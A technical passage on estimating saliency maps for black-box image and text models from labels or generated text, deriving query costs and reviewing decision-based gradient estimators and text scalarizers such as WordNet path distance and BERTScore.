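Take a classifier with a flat boundary, which answers "goldfish" when $w \cdot x + b > 0$, with $w$ scaled to length 1. The photograph's margin, its distance to the nearest point where the label changes, is then $m = w \cdot x + b$. A noisy copy keeps its label when $m + w \cdot z > 0$, and $w \cdot z$ is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function and $\varphi$ for its density,

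$$p(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \nabla p(x) = \frac{\varphi(m/\sigma)}{\sigma}\,w$$

The gradient points along $w$, as it should, but its length $\varphi(m/\sigma)/\sigma$ collapses when the margin is several times the noise.

The calculation below estimates how many more queries labels need than scores for an equally accurate map. It is original, not a published result. It assumes that the boundary is flat as far as the noise reaches, that the noise is independent and unclipped, and that the same image always gets the same label. It also assumes that the score is linear, with its gradient along $w$. The user subtracts the unperturbed image's score from each score, and centres the labels by subtracting their mean $p$, which the user can estimate from the labels already collected.

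As before, let $a_i$ be the standard normal component of the $i$-th noise pattern along $w$, and $b_i$ its component along any other axis. Leaving out a common factor of $1/\sigma$, the estimate has

$$\text{along } w:\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i - p)\,a_i \approx \varphi(m/\sigma), \qquad \text{elsewhere}:\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i - p)\,b_i$$

The components elsewhere have mean zero and variance $p(1-p)/n$, and there are about $d$ of them. The cosine similarity to the true direction follows as it did for scores:

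$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{d}{n}\cdot\dfrac{p(1-p)}{\varphi(m/\sigma)^2}}}$$

For linear scores the second fraction equals 1, so it is the factor by which labels raise the number of queries.

| $m/\sigma$ | Copies that keep the label | Queries needed, relative to scores | Expected label changes in 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 500 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.3 | 159 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 7.6 | 23 |
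| 3 | 99.87% | 69 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 99.997% | 1,770 | 0.03 |

Close to the boundary, a label is almost as informative as a score. At a margin of four noise widths ($m/\sigma = 4$), it is nearly useless. Each noisy copy of a 224 by 224 photograph is about 388$\sigma$ from the original, almost a hundred times the margin, but nearly all of that movement is parallel to the boundary. The label therefore changes only once in about 31,600 queries, and 97 out of 100 runs of 1,000 queries would produce no change. When the label does change, the noise pattern responsible provides about as much information as 18 scored queries.

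With centred labels, those runs yield a blank map, which means only that the margin is large compared with the noise. The outcome is worse without centring, because every unchanged label adds its noise pattern to the total and the user gets a speckled picture that contains no information about the model.

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) gives a formula for the expected cosine with labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, which allows a check. For labels without random errors, the formula gives the same factor of 1.6 ($\pi/2$) at the boundary. The labels are not centred, however, so at $m/\sigma = 4$ the factor is 14 million instead of 1,770. Subtracting the photograph's own label works nearly as well as subtracting the mean, except close to the boundary, where it doubles the factor.

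### Adding more noise

The table suggests raising $\sigma$ until labels change often. In the linear case this always helps, but only a little once $\sigma$ reaches $m$, where the factor is already down to 2.3.

Noise may not have to be extreme to change a real network's label. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, searched for label changes on the ResNet-50 network by adding Gaussian noise to photographs. They found the changes at a median distance of 46.7, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Over about 150,000 values, that is a typical change of 0.12 per value, or 12% of the range, which is within the 10–20% that looked best for SmoothGrad. The search keeps only noise that changes the label, so other noise of the same size may leave the label unchanged.

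More noise also changes what the map explains, because it reaches boundaries further away. Suppose the goldfish photograph lies at distance 1 from the boundary with "tench", another fish, and at distance 2 from the boundary with "orange", and that the two boundaries are at right angles. The label survives if the noise crosses neither, so

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sigma}\right)$$

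At $\sigma = 0.5$, the direction that separates goldfish from tench has 413 times as much weight in the gradient as the one that separates goldfish from orange. The ratio falls to 5.2 at $\sigma = 1$ and 1.8 at $\sigma = 2$. The map at $\sigma = 0.5$ therefore shows what distinguishes this goldfish from a tench. At $\sigma = 2$ the map mixes both contrasts, and a reader who sees only the heatmap cannot separate them. Adding noise also makes the map less relevant to the clean picture, because it explains the labels of noisy images that users would not submit.

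### Starting from the boundary

A user can also move the image to the boundary instead of making the noise reach it. The user picks a second image that the model labels differently and queries the midpoint of the straight line between it and the goldfish photograph. The label there shows which half of the line contains a change of label. Repeating the step on that half, and so on, locates the change to within a millionth of the line's length after twenty queries.

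Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used this search in research on adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Their estimator can serve a saliency map without the rest of the attack. At a boundary image $x_b$, it takes $n$ random directions $u_i$ of length 1 and averages

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y(x_b + \delta u_i)\,u_i$$

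where $y$ is $+1$ for "goldfish" and $-1$ for any other answer (Chen and colleagues use the opposite signs) and $\delta$ is a small step. Half the answers are now of each kind, so the labels are centred automatically.

The target of this estimate is the gradient of the lead that goldfish has over its strongest rival:

$$D(x) = S_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} S_k(x)$$

The boundary is where $D = 0$. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the angle between the estimator's expectation and that gradient:

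$$\cos\angle\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat v],\, \nabla D(x_b)\big) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{9L^2\delta^2 d^2}{8\,\|\nabla D(x_b)\|^2}$$

$L$ limits how fast the gradient of $D$ can change, so the bound depends on how curved the boundary is relative to how steep the lead is. The bound approaches 1 as $\delta$ shrinks. The theorem applies only at the boundary and requires $D$ to be smooth, which is true of a ReLU network only between its kinks.

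It also describes only the expectation, which assumes an unlimited number of queries. For a finite number, the factor of 1.6 applies. With 150,528 pixel values, the expected similarity is 6.5% after 1,000 queries, 20% after 10,000 and 54% after 100,000, compared with 8.1%, 25% and 63% for linear scores. The search therefore makes labels almost as informative as linear scores, but it doesn't reduce the loss of similarity that comes from having many pixels.

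The search does not have to be exact. In the settings that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues list for the method, the search stops when the remaining interval is $d^{-3/2}$ times the distance from the boundary image to the photograph, which takes about 26 halvings for an image of this size. The step $\delta$ is $\sqrt d$ times that interval. Each pixel value therefore changes by about one interval, so $m/\sigma$ is at most about 1. Steps this small require the model to receive exact pixel values.

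The search also relies on every label being correct. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues randomly replaced 5% of the labels on MNIST digits, the method's final images lay almost four times as far from the originals as before (0.022 against 0.006). By their formula, such errors increase the number of queries needed for averaging at the boundary by only 23%. However, a single wrong label during the search can leave the user averaging in the wrong place.

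Even a perfect boundary estimate describes the model at $x_b$, where the top two classes tie, rather than at the original image. In the linear case this makes no difference, since $w$ is the same everywhere. In a real network, the boundary direction can depend on the second image. For example, a line from the goldfish towards a photograph of a cat ends at a blend of the two, where the class closest in score to goldfish is probably not tench. The map also shows only what changes the difference between the two classes' scores, so scales that raise both scores equally stay dark, even if they contribute a lot to the goldfish score.

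The boundary point nearest to the photograph is not necessarily the best one to use. The boundary direction there is parallel to the line back to the photograph, a condition that Chen and colleagues' convergence proof relies on. The map would therefore just be the difference between the photograph and the boundary image. That difference is the smallest change that alters the label, and it may be an adversarial pattern.

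### Measuring the distance along a direction

Labels can also be used to measure a quantity that varies continuously, the distance $r(v)$ that a photograph moves along a direction $v$ of length 1 before its label changes. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) starts from this distance and finds it by binary search. Binary search works only in a small region, because the label can change more than once along a line. Over a larger region, a finer scan has to come first.

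Differentiating $r$ by finite differences would take a whole search for every noise pattern. Cheng and colleagues found that one query gives the sign of the change. Turn the direction slightly, to $v + \epsilon u$, and query the image at the old distance $r(v)$. If the label has already changed there, the boundary has come closer; if not, it has moved away. Their estimate of the gradient is the sum of the noise patterns weighted by these signs:

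$$\hat G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{sign}\big(r(v+\epsilon u_i) - r(v)\big)\,u_i$$

They also propose treating each noise pattern and its sign as a labelled example and finding the vector that separates the positive examples from the negative ones by the widest gap. They consider this more accurate in principle, but the two versions performed about equally in their tests.

Each answer compares two distances. *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons* shows that comparisons alone are enough to estimate a good direction of improvement, and its algorithms use the fewest comparisons possible.

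The derivative of $r$, however, is taken over directions and not over pixel values. In the linear case, with $c = -w \cdot v$ for the speed at which $v$ approaches the boundary,

$$r(v) = \frac{m}{c}, \qquad \nabla r = \frac{m}{c^2}\,\big(w + c\,v\big)$$

The vector in brackets is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$. For a random direction, $c$ is tiny and this part is nearly all of $w$. As $v$ turns towards the shortest path to the boundary, $c$ approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks to zero. A user who finds the nearest boundary and then draws this gradient as a map therefore gets a blank picture. Before the search reaches that point, the map shows how to redirect a change so that a smaller one flips the label, which is different from showing which pixels support the label.

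If $r$ is smooth and its gradient is bounded, the convergence theorem for Sign-OPT bounds the average size of $\nabla r$ during the search by a term of order $\sqrt{d/T} + d/\sqrt{n}$ after $T$ steps with $n$ signs each. This guarantees progress towards a direction that small turns cannot improve, but not an accurate map at any given step.

The distance to the boundary can be used more directly by holding $v$ fixed and shifting the photograph. The distance is then $(w \cdot x + b)/c$, a linear function of the pixels with gradient $w/c$, so it behaves like a score. But measuring it precisely is an inefficient use of queries, because each measurement takes a binary search of at least twenty, while single labels at the boundary require only 1.6 times as many queries as scores.

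### Signs instead of sizes

Some label-only searches change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, and look for the pattern of signs that reaches the boundary with the smallest change. They flip the signs in one block of values, keep the flip if it brings the boundary closer, and go on to smaller blocks. Liu and colleagues say that such searches implicitly approximate the sign of the true gradient of the classification loss. The linear case supports this, since the boundary is nearest along the pattern whose signs are all opposite to those of $w$.

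The theorems show that this is possible, not that it is cheap. One of them says how many random sign patterns guarantee, with probability $1 - \eta$, that at least one has a cosine of $\zeta$ with the gradient:

$$N \geq \ln(1/\eta)\; e^{C d \zeta^2}, \qquad C \geq 1$$

For a 224 by 224 image and 95% confidence, a cosine of 0.01 requires about ten million patterns. For a cosine of 0.1, the number of patterns required has more than 650 digits, but averaging labels at the boundary reaches that cosine after about 2,400 queries.

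The theorem about the block search is more useful. With signs coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the number of correct signs minus the number of wrong ones is at least

$$\frac{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|_1}{G_{\max}}\,(1 - \varpi)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $G_{\max}$ limits the size of its largest derivative, and $\varpi$ collects the errors made in choosing blocks. Suppose there are no such errors and the average derivative is a tenth of the largest. The theorem then guarantees that 55% of the signs are correct, when guessing would give 50%.

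No search can be guaranteed to identify an arbitrary pattern of 150,528 signs in fewer than 150,528 yes-or-no queries, because each answer carries at most one bit. The limit is lower when answers carry more information. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) cites a lower bound of $d/\log_2(d+1)$ queries for $d$ signs, about 8,800 here, when each answer gives the number of wrong signs. The paper works with loss values, which a label-only service does not return.

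An attack can succeed without the full sign pattern. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the correct signs for the 30% of values with the largest derivatives led to misclassification in about 70% of cases. A saliency map also needs the sizes of the derivatives to rank pixels. With signs alone, a pixel that decides the label and one that hardly affects it both receive 1 or $-1$.

The starting pattern that Liu and colleagues recommend also poses a problem for explanations. They build it from the photograph's frequency content, without querying the model, and report that it agrees with the true gradient sign better than random patterns do. This helps an attacker, but any part of an explanation that comes from the photograph alone would be the same for every model, including one that ignores the fish. The pattern also relies on a correlation between a photograph's frequency content and the model's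 sensitivity, which varies between models. In the brightness channel, the correlation was 0.81 for a vision transformer but 0.03 for ResNet-50, although the paper's text describes the relationship as strong for both.

### Fewer directions

As with scores, drawing the noise from a smaller set of patterns reduces the number of queries needed for images with many pixel values. *QEBA Query Efficient Boundary Based Blackbox Attack* (2020) does this at the decision boundary, using a "representative subspace". If the noise varies in $k$ directions, the factor of 1.6 multiplies $k$ instead of $d$. After 1,000 queries at the boundary, the similarity within 100 directions is about 93%.

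Away from the boundary, coarse noise helps labels in a second way. If the photograph is divided into a 16 by 16 grid and all 588 values in a cell get the same noise, pixels within a cell that push the label in the same direction move together, and their effects add up. If the grid patterns capture a tenth of the squared length of $w$, noise of the same visible strength moves the image 7.7 times as far towards or away from the boundary, and $m/\sigma$ falls from 4 to an effective 0.52. With 1,000 queries, the similarity within the grid is about 83%, whereas pixel-by-pixel noise would most likely have produced a blank map. The similarity to the full gradient is only 26%, because nine tenths of its squared length lies outside the grid.

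The gain depends on how well the patterns match the gradient. A random set of 256 directions would hold a share of only 256 in 150,528 and leave $m/\sigma$ at 4. Liu and colleagues observe that neighbouring pixels tend to share a gradient sign, which favours coarse patterns. They group the pixels into runs of equal sign, which reduces about 150,000 unknowns to between 6,000 and 20,000. They also note that when a group contains conflicting signs, the contributions offset each other. In a saliency map, such a region would look unimportant even if the model depended on a fine texture there.

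Treating every pixel as a separate unknown also has a drawback. *Bias in Zeroth-Order Normal Estimation for Decision-Based Attacks* reports that, with limited queries, only a small set of important pixels gets reliable estimates, while random fluctuations dominate most of the others. In the linear case, after 1,000 queries at the boundary, a value's estimate is two standard errors above zero only if its weight is at least about 31 times the typical one. No more than 159 of the 150,528 values can meet that condition, whatever the classifier.

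### Integrated gradients on smoothed labels

Integrated gradients gave zero for a bare label. With $p$ in place of $h$, the method works again. Let the baseline image $x'$ lie on the other side of a flat boundary, so that $m' = w \cdot x' + b$ is negative. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the photograph, the margin is $m' + \alpha(m - m')$, and the integral can be solved exactly:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,w_i\;\frac{\Phi(m/\sigma) - \Phi(m'/\sigma)}{m - m'}$$

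Because $w \cdot (x - x') = m - m'$, the values add up to $p(x) - p(x')$, so completeness holds for the smoothed label. For the one-pixel classifier with a threshold of 0.5, a black baseline and 15% noise, a white pixel receives a value of 0.999, although the gradient of $p$ there is only 0.01.

The noise size barely affects this result when both images are several noise widths from the boundary. The difference between the two $\Phi$ terms is then close to 1, and each pixel receives the fraction $(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i/(m - m')$. A large margin no longer ruins the map, because the path crosses the boundary.

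Nearly all the signal comes from near that crossing. If the path runs from 12 noise widths outside the goldfish region to 8 inside, 95% of the total comes from the fifth of the path within two noise widths of the boundary. GEEX scatters its queries over the whole path, so most of them would fall where the label almost never changes. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, scattering queries evenly takes about 11 times as many as linear scores would need. If the user finds the crossing first and makes all the queries there, it takes 1.6 times as many.

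The second procedure is the boundary estimate again, multiplied by the difference between photograph and baseline. For a curved boundary with a single crossing and little noise,

$$\text{IG}_i \approx \frac{(x_i - x'_i)\,n_i}{\mathbf{n} \cdot (x - x')}$$

where $\mathbf{n}$ is the boundary direction at the crossing. With a black baseline, the crossing is a darkened copy of the photograph, at the brightness where the model first answers "goldfish". The map explains what tips the label in that dim picture. For a real class score, integrated gradients would also count everything that raises the model's confidence afterwards, and a label contains none of it.

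The choice of baseline therefore matters even more than it does for scores. If the model also labels the black image "goldfish", $p(x) - p(x')$ is close to zero, and the map is either blank or has positive and negative values that cancel. If the path enters the goldfish region, leaves it and enters it again, the map adds the two entries and subtracts the exit. Each crossing has its own boundary direction and possibly its own rival class.

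## How can a label or a sentence be turned into a number to differentiate?

The indicator $h$ falls from 1 to 0 whether noise changes "goldfish" to "tench" or to "orange", although most people would call "orange" a much bigger mistake. A user can replace $h$ with a number that distinguishes the two mistakes. Any number computed from a label or a text and used in place of the missing class score is a surrogate loss, and some papers call the function that computes it a scalarizer.

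Let $s(x)$ be such a number for the model's answer to image $x$. If the same image always gets the same answer, $s$ is a step function like $h$ and needs the same smoothing with noise. The boundary formula for hard labels gains one factor:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(x+z)\big] = \int_{B} \Delta s(u)\,\mathbf{n}(u)\,\mu(u-x)\,dA(u)$$

$B$ now includes every surface where the answer changes, and $\Delta s(u)$ is the jump in $s$ on crossing the surface at $u$ in the direction $\mathbf{n}(u)$. For $h$, the jump is 1 at the edge of the goldfish region and 0 at every other boundary. The model determines where the boundaries lie, so the surrogate loss affects only how much weight each one gets.

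### Path distance between labels

WordNet is a database of English that arranges noun meanings in a hierarchy, where each link leads from a meaning to a more general one. ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, so a path connects any two of them. For services that return only a label, Zhang and colleagues propose the length of the shortest path between the predicted class and the true class as the surrogate loss.

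In a hypothetical example, a model correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat. In a simplified hierarchy, "tabby cat" and "Egyptian cat" both sit directly below "domestic cat", so they are two links apart, and "minivan" is ten links away from both. The boundary with "Egyptian cat" depends only on the coat and lies one noise width from the photograph. The boundary with "minivan" depends only on the animal's outline and lies two noise widths away. Noisy copies of the photograph that fall beyond both boundaries get the label "minivan". Out of 1,000 noisy copies, about 822 keep their label, 155 change to "Egyptian cat" and 23 change to "minivan".

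The table shows how three surrogate losses use these answers. Its last column is based on the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of labels with linear scores, including that the user subtracts the mean.

| Number computed from the label | Tabby / Egyptian cat / minivan | Weight of coat relative to outline | Queries needed, relative to scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 1 / 0 / 0 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
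| 1/(1 + distance) | 1 / 0.33 / 0.09 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Minus the distance | 0 / −2 / −10 | 0.9 | 5.2 |

With the indicator, the coat dominates the map because noise changes the label to "Egyptian cat" much more often than to "minivan". The path distance counts each of the rare "minivan" answers five times as much as an "Egyptian cat" answer, which makes the outline about as prominent as the coat. The indicator map shows what keeps the label exactly "tabby cat", while the path-distance map shows what keeps the answer close to it in meaning. A user might want either, but the path distance needs about twice as many queries because so much of its signal comes from 23 answers.

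The middle row uses a standard conversion from distance to similarity, which *Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) applied to its distance measures. The conversion compresses long distances so much that the map is closer to the indicator's. The model's behaviour can't show which version is right.

A photograph far from every decision boundary still gets a blank map. The path distance is most useful when the model's answer is already wrong. Suppose the model labels the tabby "minivan" and noise changes the label to "Siamese cat", another domestic cat. The indicator for "tabby cat" stays at 0, but the path distance drops from 10 to 2, so the user learns which noise moved the answer towards cats.

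### Similar meaning, different appearance

The path distance treats every link as equally long, but WordNet links cover very different distances in meaning. *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (2011) gives the examples of a link from "rabbit ears" to "television antenna", which is almost the same thing, and a link from "phytoplankton" to "living thing". The paper's alternative measure, based on how much information two meanings share, agreed with people's similarity judgments better than counting links did. But those judgments were also about meaning, while a classifier works from appearance.

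Lu (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs*, compared visual similarity, measured from the outputs of the image classifier GoogLeNet, with path distance in WordNet. The two measures largely agreed for "Egyptian cat", with tabby, tiger and Siamese cats on both lists of nearest classes. For "mushroom", the nearest classes by appearance were other fungi, such as bolete and agaric, while the nearest by path were cucumber, artichoke, cardoon, broccoli and cauliflower. A change from "mushroom" to "agaric" is therefore a bigger mistake by path distance than a change to "cucumber". Likewise, a football helmet was visually close to a soccer ball but far from it in WordNet.

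Brust and Denzler compared semantic and visual similarity over all pairs of classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They averaged five measures of semantic similarity, one of them based on path length, and five of visual similarity. The rank correlation between the two averages was 0.23, compared with 0.17 for a baseline that recorded only whether two classes were the same. For the confusions of five ResNet-32 classifiers, which are more relevant to a saliency map, the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.21 for the baseline. So the hierarchy contains a little information about which classes a model confuses, though newer classifiers may make different mistakes.

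The strongest disagreements they show all pair "forest" with an animal that people often photograph in front of trees. Suppose noise changes the label of a deer in a wood to "forest". The new label describes the picture quite well, but the dictionary's path from "deer" to "forest" is long, so the pixels responsible for the change get a large weight. A reader of the heatmap could mistake this weight for strong dependence on the background, when part of it comes from how the dictionary arranges the two words.

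### The true label or the model's own answer

Zhang and colleagues measure the distance to the true label because they treat the surrogate loss as a measure of performance. When the model is right, this is also the distance to its own answer, but the two distances differ for the tabby that the model labels "minivan". The distance to "tabby cat" produces a map of what would bring the answer closer to the truth, while the distance to "minivan" produces a map of what keeps the answer from changing.

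Only the second map shows the evidence that makes the model choose one vehicle over another, so the maps are not just negatives of each other. A change from "minivan" to "pickup truck" affects the distance to "minivan" but hardly affects the distance to the true label, "tabby cat", because both vehicles are about equally far from a cat.

Someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer should measure the distance from that answer. The distance to the true label suits a developer looking for the cause of an error in labelled data, but most images sent to a deployed service have no recorded true label.

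Measuring from the true label also makes subtracting the mean more important, because the distance can stay at 10 for every noisy copy, whereas the distance to the model's own answer would stay at 0. A positive value in the gradient of a distance means that brightening that pixel moves the answer further away.

Zhang and colleagues ran one experiment on a label-only service, Google's Vision API. They used estimated gradients to alter 50 images, with up to 10,000 queries per image. The strongest alterations fooled the API on 41 images, compared with 32 for the best rival method. The experiment measured how easily the service is fooled, not whether a saliency map is faithful.

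### From a sentence to a number

Models that answer in text change the quantity to explain. As *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out, it may be a set of token probabilities, a generated string, object boxes or a corrected answer where it used to be one class score. If the service does reveal the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word), the natural choice is the probability that the model would write its original answer again. For an answer of $\ell$ tokens $a_1, \dots, a_\ell$,

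$$s(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p\big(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1},\, x\big)$$

With a single token, the average log probability is just the log probability of a class. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) extended the explanation library Captum to text generation in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*. Captum sums the log probabilities instead of averaging them, which gives the same map up to a constant factor. The user can also choose a string that the model did not write, or another quantity such as the entropy of the token distribution.

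A service that lists only the few most probable tokens may not be enough. After a strong change to the input, a token of the original answer can become so improbable that it drops off the list, as Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. Their framework, MExGen, attributes the output of text models to parts of the input text and includes several scalarizers for services that reveal no probabilities.

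The simplest way to deal with text is to ask for a label. Zhang and colleagues prompt the model to complete the sentence "The input image belongs to ..." with a WordNet category, so that the path distance applies again. But the model's answer may be a more general category. "Domestic cat" is correct for a tabby but lies one link away, so noise that only makes the answer less specific registers as a small error. Some words also have several places in the hierarchy. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, so the user has to pick a meaning before measuring a path. The fixed format also changes the question, because a model that would have written "a cat asleep on a car" now has to name either the cat or the car, and the map explains that choice.

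The other approach keeps the free text and measures how similar each new answer is to a reference. One such measure uses embeddings, vectors that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. With $e(a)$ for the embedding of the new answer and $e(a^*)$ for that of the reference,

$$s = \frac{e(a)\cdot e(a^*)}{\|e(a)\|\,\|e(a^*)\|}$$

Zhang and colleagues take the embeddings from an open multimodal model because they reason that models with similar training data or designs share much of their knowledge. They use the open model only to compare texts, not for its gradients. Their reference is the correct answer, while MExGen's is the original output of the model being explained, so the difference between explaining an error and explaining a decision also applies to text.

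A single vector has to summarise the whole sentence. BERTScore, which MExGen also includes, compares the tokens instead. It computes an embedding for each token in its context and matches each one with its closest counterpart in the other text:

$$P = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i \in a} \max_{j \in a^*} \cos(e_i, e_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|a^*|}\sum_{j \in a^*} \max_{i \in a} \cos(e_i, e_j), \qquad s = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

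$P$ is low if the new answer contains something that the reference lacks, and $R$ is low if it leaves something out.

BARTScore gives the new answer to a second text model and averages the log probabilities that this model assigns to the reference's tokens. This is the formula for token probabilities above, with the new answer replacing the image and the second model replacing the closed one. MExGen also offers a scalarizer based on entailment models, which estimate whether one sentence follows from another. It takes the log-odds that the new answer follows from the original and can combine them with the log-odds that the original follows from the new answer.

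All these measures add a second model to the explanation, and its idea of which sentences are alike sets the height of every jump.

Some services choose their words at random, so the user can estimate an answer's probability from the share of repeated queries that return it, even if the service doesn't report probabilities. Free text seldom repeats word for word, so the user needs a fixed format or an entailment model to decide which responses count as the same answer.

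For an estimated gradient, though, repeating a query on the same noisy copy wastes queries. A single sample, scored 1 or 0, equals the hidden probability on average, and the likelihood-ratio estimator averages over copies anyway. Suppose the probability averages 0.9 and the noise typically moves it by 0.1. In the linear case, one sample per copy takes about 9 times as many queries as reading the probability would, and ten samples per copy take about 18 times as many. The random choice of words even helps, because the samples' average varies smoothly with the pixels in places where a deterministic answer would not change.

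### When similarity misses the fact

Suppose a user asks which of two cars is faster and the model answers "the left car is faster". The opposite answer, "the right car is faster", differs in one of five words. We can see how this affects a surrogate loss by using a simple embedding that counts each word.

| New answer | Similarity to "the left car is faster" | Similarity to "the right car is faster" | Difference |
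|---|---|---|---|
| the left car is faster | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| the vehicle on the left is quicker | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| the right car is faster | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| the left car is slower | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

In the first column, the opposite answer has a higher similarity than a correct rewording. In the boundary formula, the jump is therefore 0.20 where the model's answer reverses and 0.40 where only its wording changes. This problem is worse for text than for labels, because every possible wording has its own region and noise may cross many boundaries unrelated to the cars' speed. The resulting map could mostly show which pixels affect the model's wording.

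Learned embeddings are subtler than word counts but have a related weakness. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, a sentence-embedding model, and a long sentence about university grants. When "may be available" was changed to "may very well be available", the two versions had a similarity of 0.96. Also negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. The error analysis in *Correlations between Word Vector Sets* (2019) found the same pattern in an older kind of embedding, with similarities that were too high for sentences with antonyms or a negation and too low for paraphrases.

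A contrastive target reduces the problem. The user writes down the answer to be explained and the alternative, and subtracts one similarity from the other, as in the last column of the table. This cancels whatever the two sentences have in common. Changing sides now produces a jump of 0.40 and rewording produces one of 0.05, so the jump at the boundary that matters is about eight times as large as the other, whereas before it was half as large.

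The last row shows what the subtraction cannot repair. "The left car is slower" means that the right car is faster, but it scores exactly like the original answer, because the two reference sentences differ only in "left" and "right". An entailment model may do better, provided that the new answer is the premise:

$$s = \operatorname{logodds}\big(a \Rightarrow \text{left is faster}\big) - \operatorname{logodds}\big(a \Rightarrow \text{right is faster}\big)$$

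It is safer still to ask the model to reply with one word, "left" or "right", and to use the indicator. The contrast resembles the lead $D(x)$ of a class over its strongest rival, and it narrows the explanation in the same way. The map shows why the model answered "left" rather than "right", but not why it treated either car as moving.

The contrast is useful even when token probabilities are available. When log probabilities are averaged over a long answer, the word that states the fact contributes only one term among many, and the rest reflect phrasing. Subtracting the total log probability of the "right" sentence from that of the "left" sentence cancels the opening "the" exactly. This leaves the log of the ratio of the probability of "left" to that of "right", plus any difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences' endings.

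Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, describe attribution from text output alone as largely unexplored. They train a surrogate for the language model to give a low score, called an energy, to a prompt paired with the model's real response, and a higher score to mismatched pairs. Some mismatches combine parts of prompts with parts of other responses, so the surrogate can't rely on recognising the general topic. They then use the trained score to find influential sentences, though these may not be faithful to the model, because the score may depend on different parts of the input than the model does. The method works on sentences, not pixels, and an image version would need a large collection of images with the model's answers. Random mismatches would also seldom include two answers that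 differ only in "left" and "right".

### How scalarizers compare on text models

MExGen provides the most direct evidence on which scalarizer to choose. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran it on three models: DistilBart, a summariser with 306 million parameters; Flan-UL2, a model with 20 billion, which they accessed through an online service; and Flan-T5-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million. They used 100 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and 200 questions from SQuAD, where the answer has to come from a given paragraph. Token probabilities were available for DistilBart and Flan-T5-Large, so the researchers could check how closely text-only explanations matched those based on probabilities.

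MExGen alters or removes sentences, phrases or words and records how the scalarizer's value changes, instead of estimating gradients. One version, C-LIME, fits a linear model to about ten altered inputs per unit of text, each with at most three units changed.

The researchers then compared how different scalarizers ranked the same units by importance. The average rank correlation between BERTScore and a scalarizer borrowed from SHAP, another explanation library, was 0.75 for DistilBart on XSUM and 0.83 for Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD. The SHAP scalarizer works almost exactly like BARTScore. The text-only scalarizers tended to produce similar rankings, which differed from those based on log probabilities. BERTScore's rankings were the closest to the log-probability rankings on XSUM and tied for closest with the SHAP scalarizer's on SQuAD.

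Monteiro Paes and colleagues also removed the top-ranked text and measured how much the output changed. An explanation usually did best when the scalarizer that produced it also measured the change, so a map should not be judged by that same scalarizer. Log probability did well under all the measures they compared, so they recommend it wherever it is available, and they name BERTScore as the best approximation to it. The case for BERTScore is stronger because BARTScore's second model was DistilBart, which was also the model under study on XSUM. This overlap should have helped BARTScore, and it is impossible with a closed service.

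In the user study, 88 machine-learning practitioners from one large technology company looked at DistilBart summaries of XSUM articles, with the supposedly important passages highlighted. They chose which explanation seemed to better describe how the model had produced the summary, and which one they preferred.

| Explanations made with | Question | BERTScore | Log probability | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
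| C-LIME | Seems more faithful | 54.5% | 35.2% | 10.2% |
| L-SHAP | Seems more faithful | 60.2% | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| C-LIME | Preferred | 62.5% | 29.5% | 8.0% |
| L-SHAP | Preferred | 64.8% | 31.8% | 3.4% |

L-SHAP, MExGen's other main version, estimates Shapley values from changes to neighbouring units. The advantage in apparent faithfulness was statistically significant, but the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (50% to 65%) is at chance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take the result to mean that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss. The study can't support that, because participants saw highlighted articles and could not know what the model had used. They say in their limitations that the study measures perception. A similarity score between texts may simply favour passages that look like the summary, and readers find such passages convincing.

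It is therefore an assumption that BERTScore will work for saliency maps of images. MExGen divides its input into perhaps a few dozen units, and removing a sentence can remove a fact that the summary repeats. Faint noise on 150,528 pixel values may leave the answer unchanged or alter only its phrasing. Summaries and answers drawn from a paragraph also share words with their input, unlike answers about a photograph. Researchers could test the assumption directly on an open image model that answers in text, by estimating maps with each scalarizer and comparing them with maps from the model's real token probabilities. The MExGen results only make BERTScore a sensible first candidate to test.

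### The GPT-Vision demonstrations

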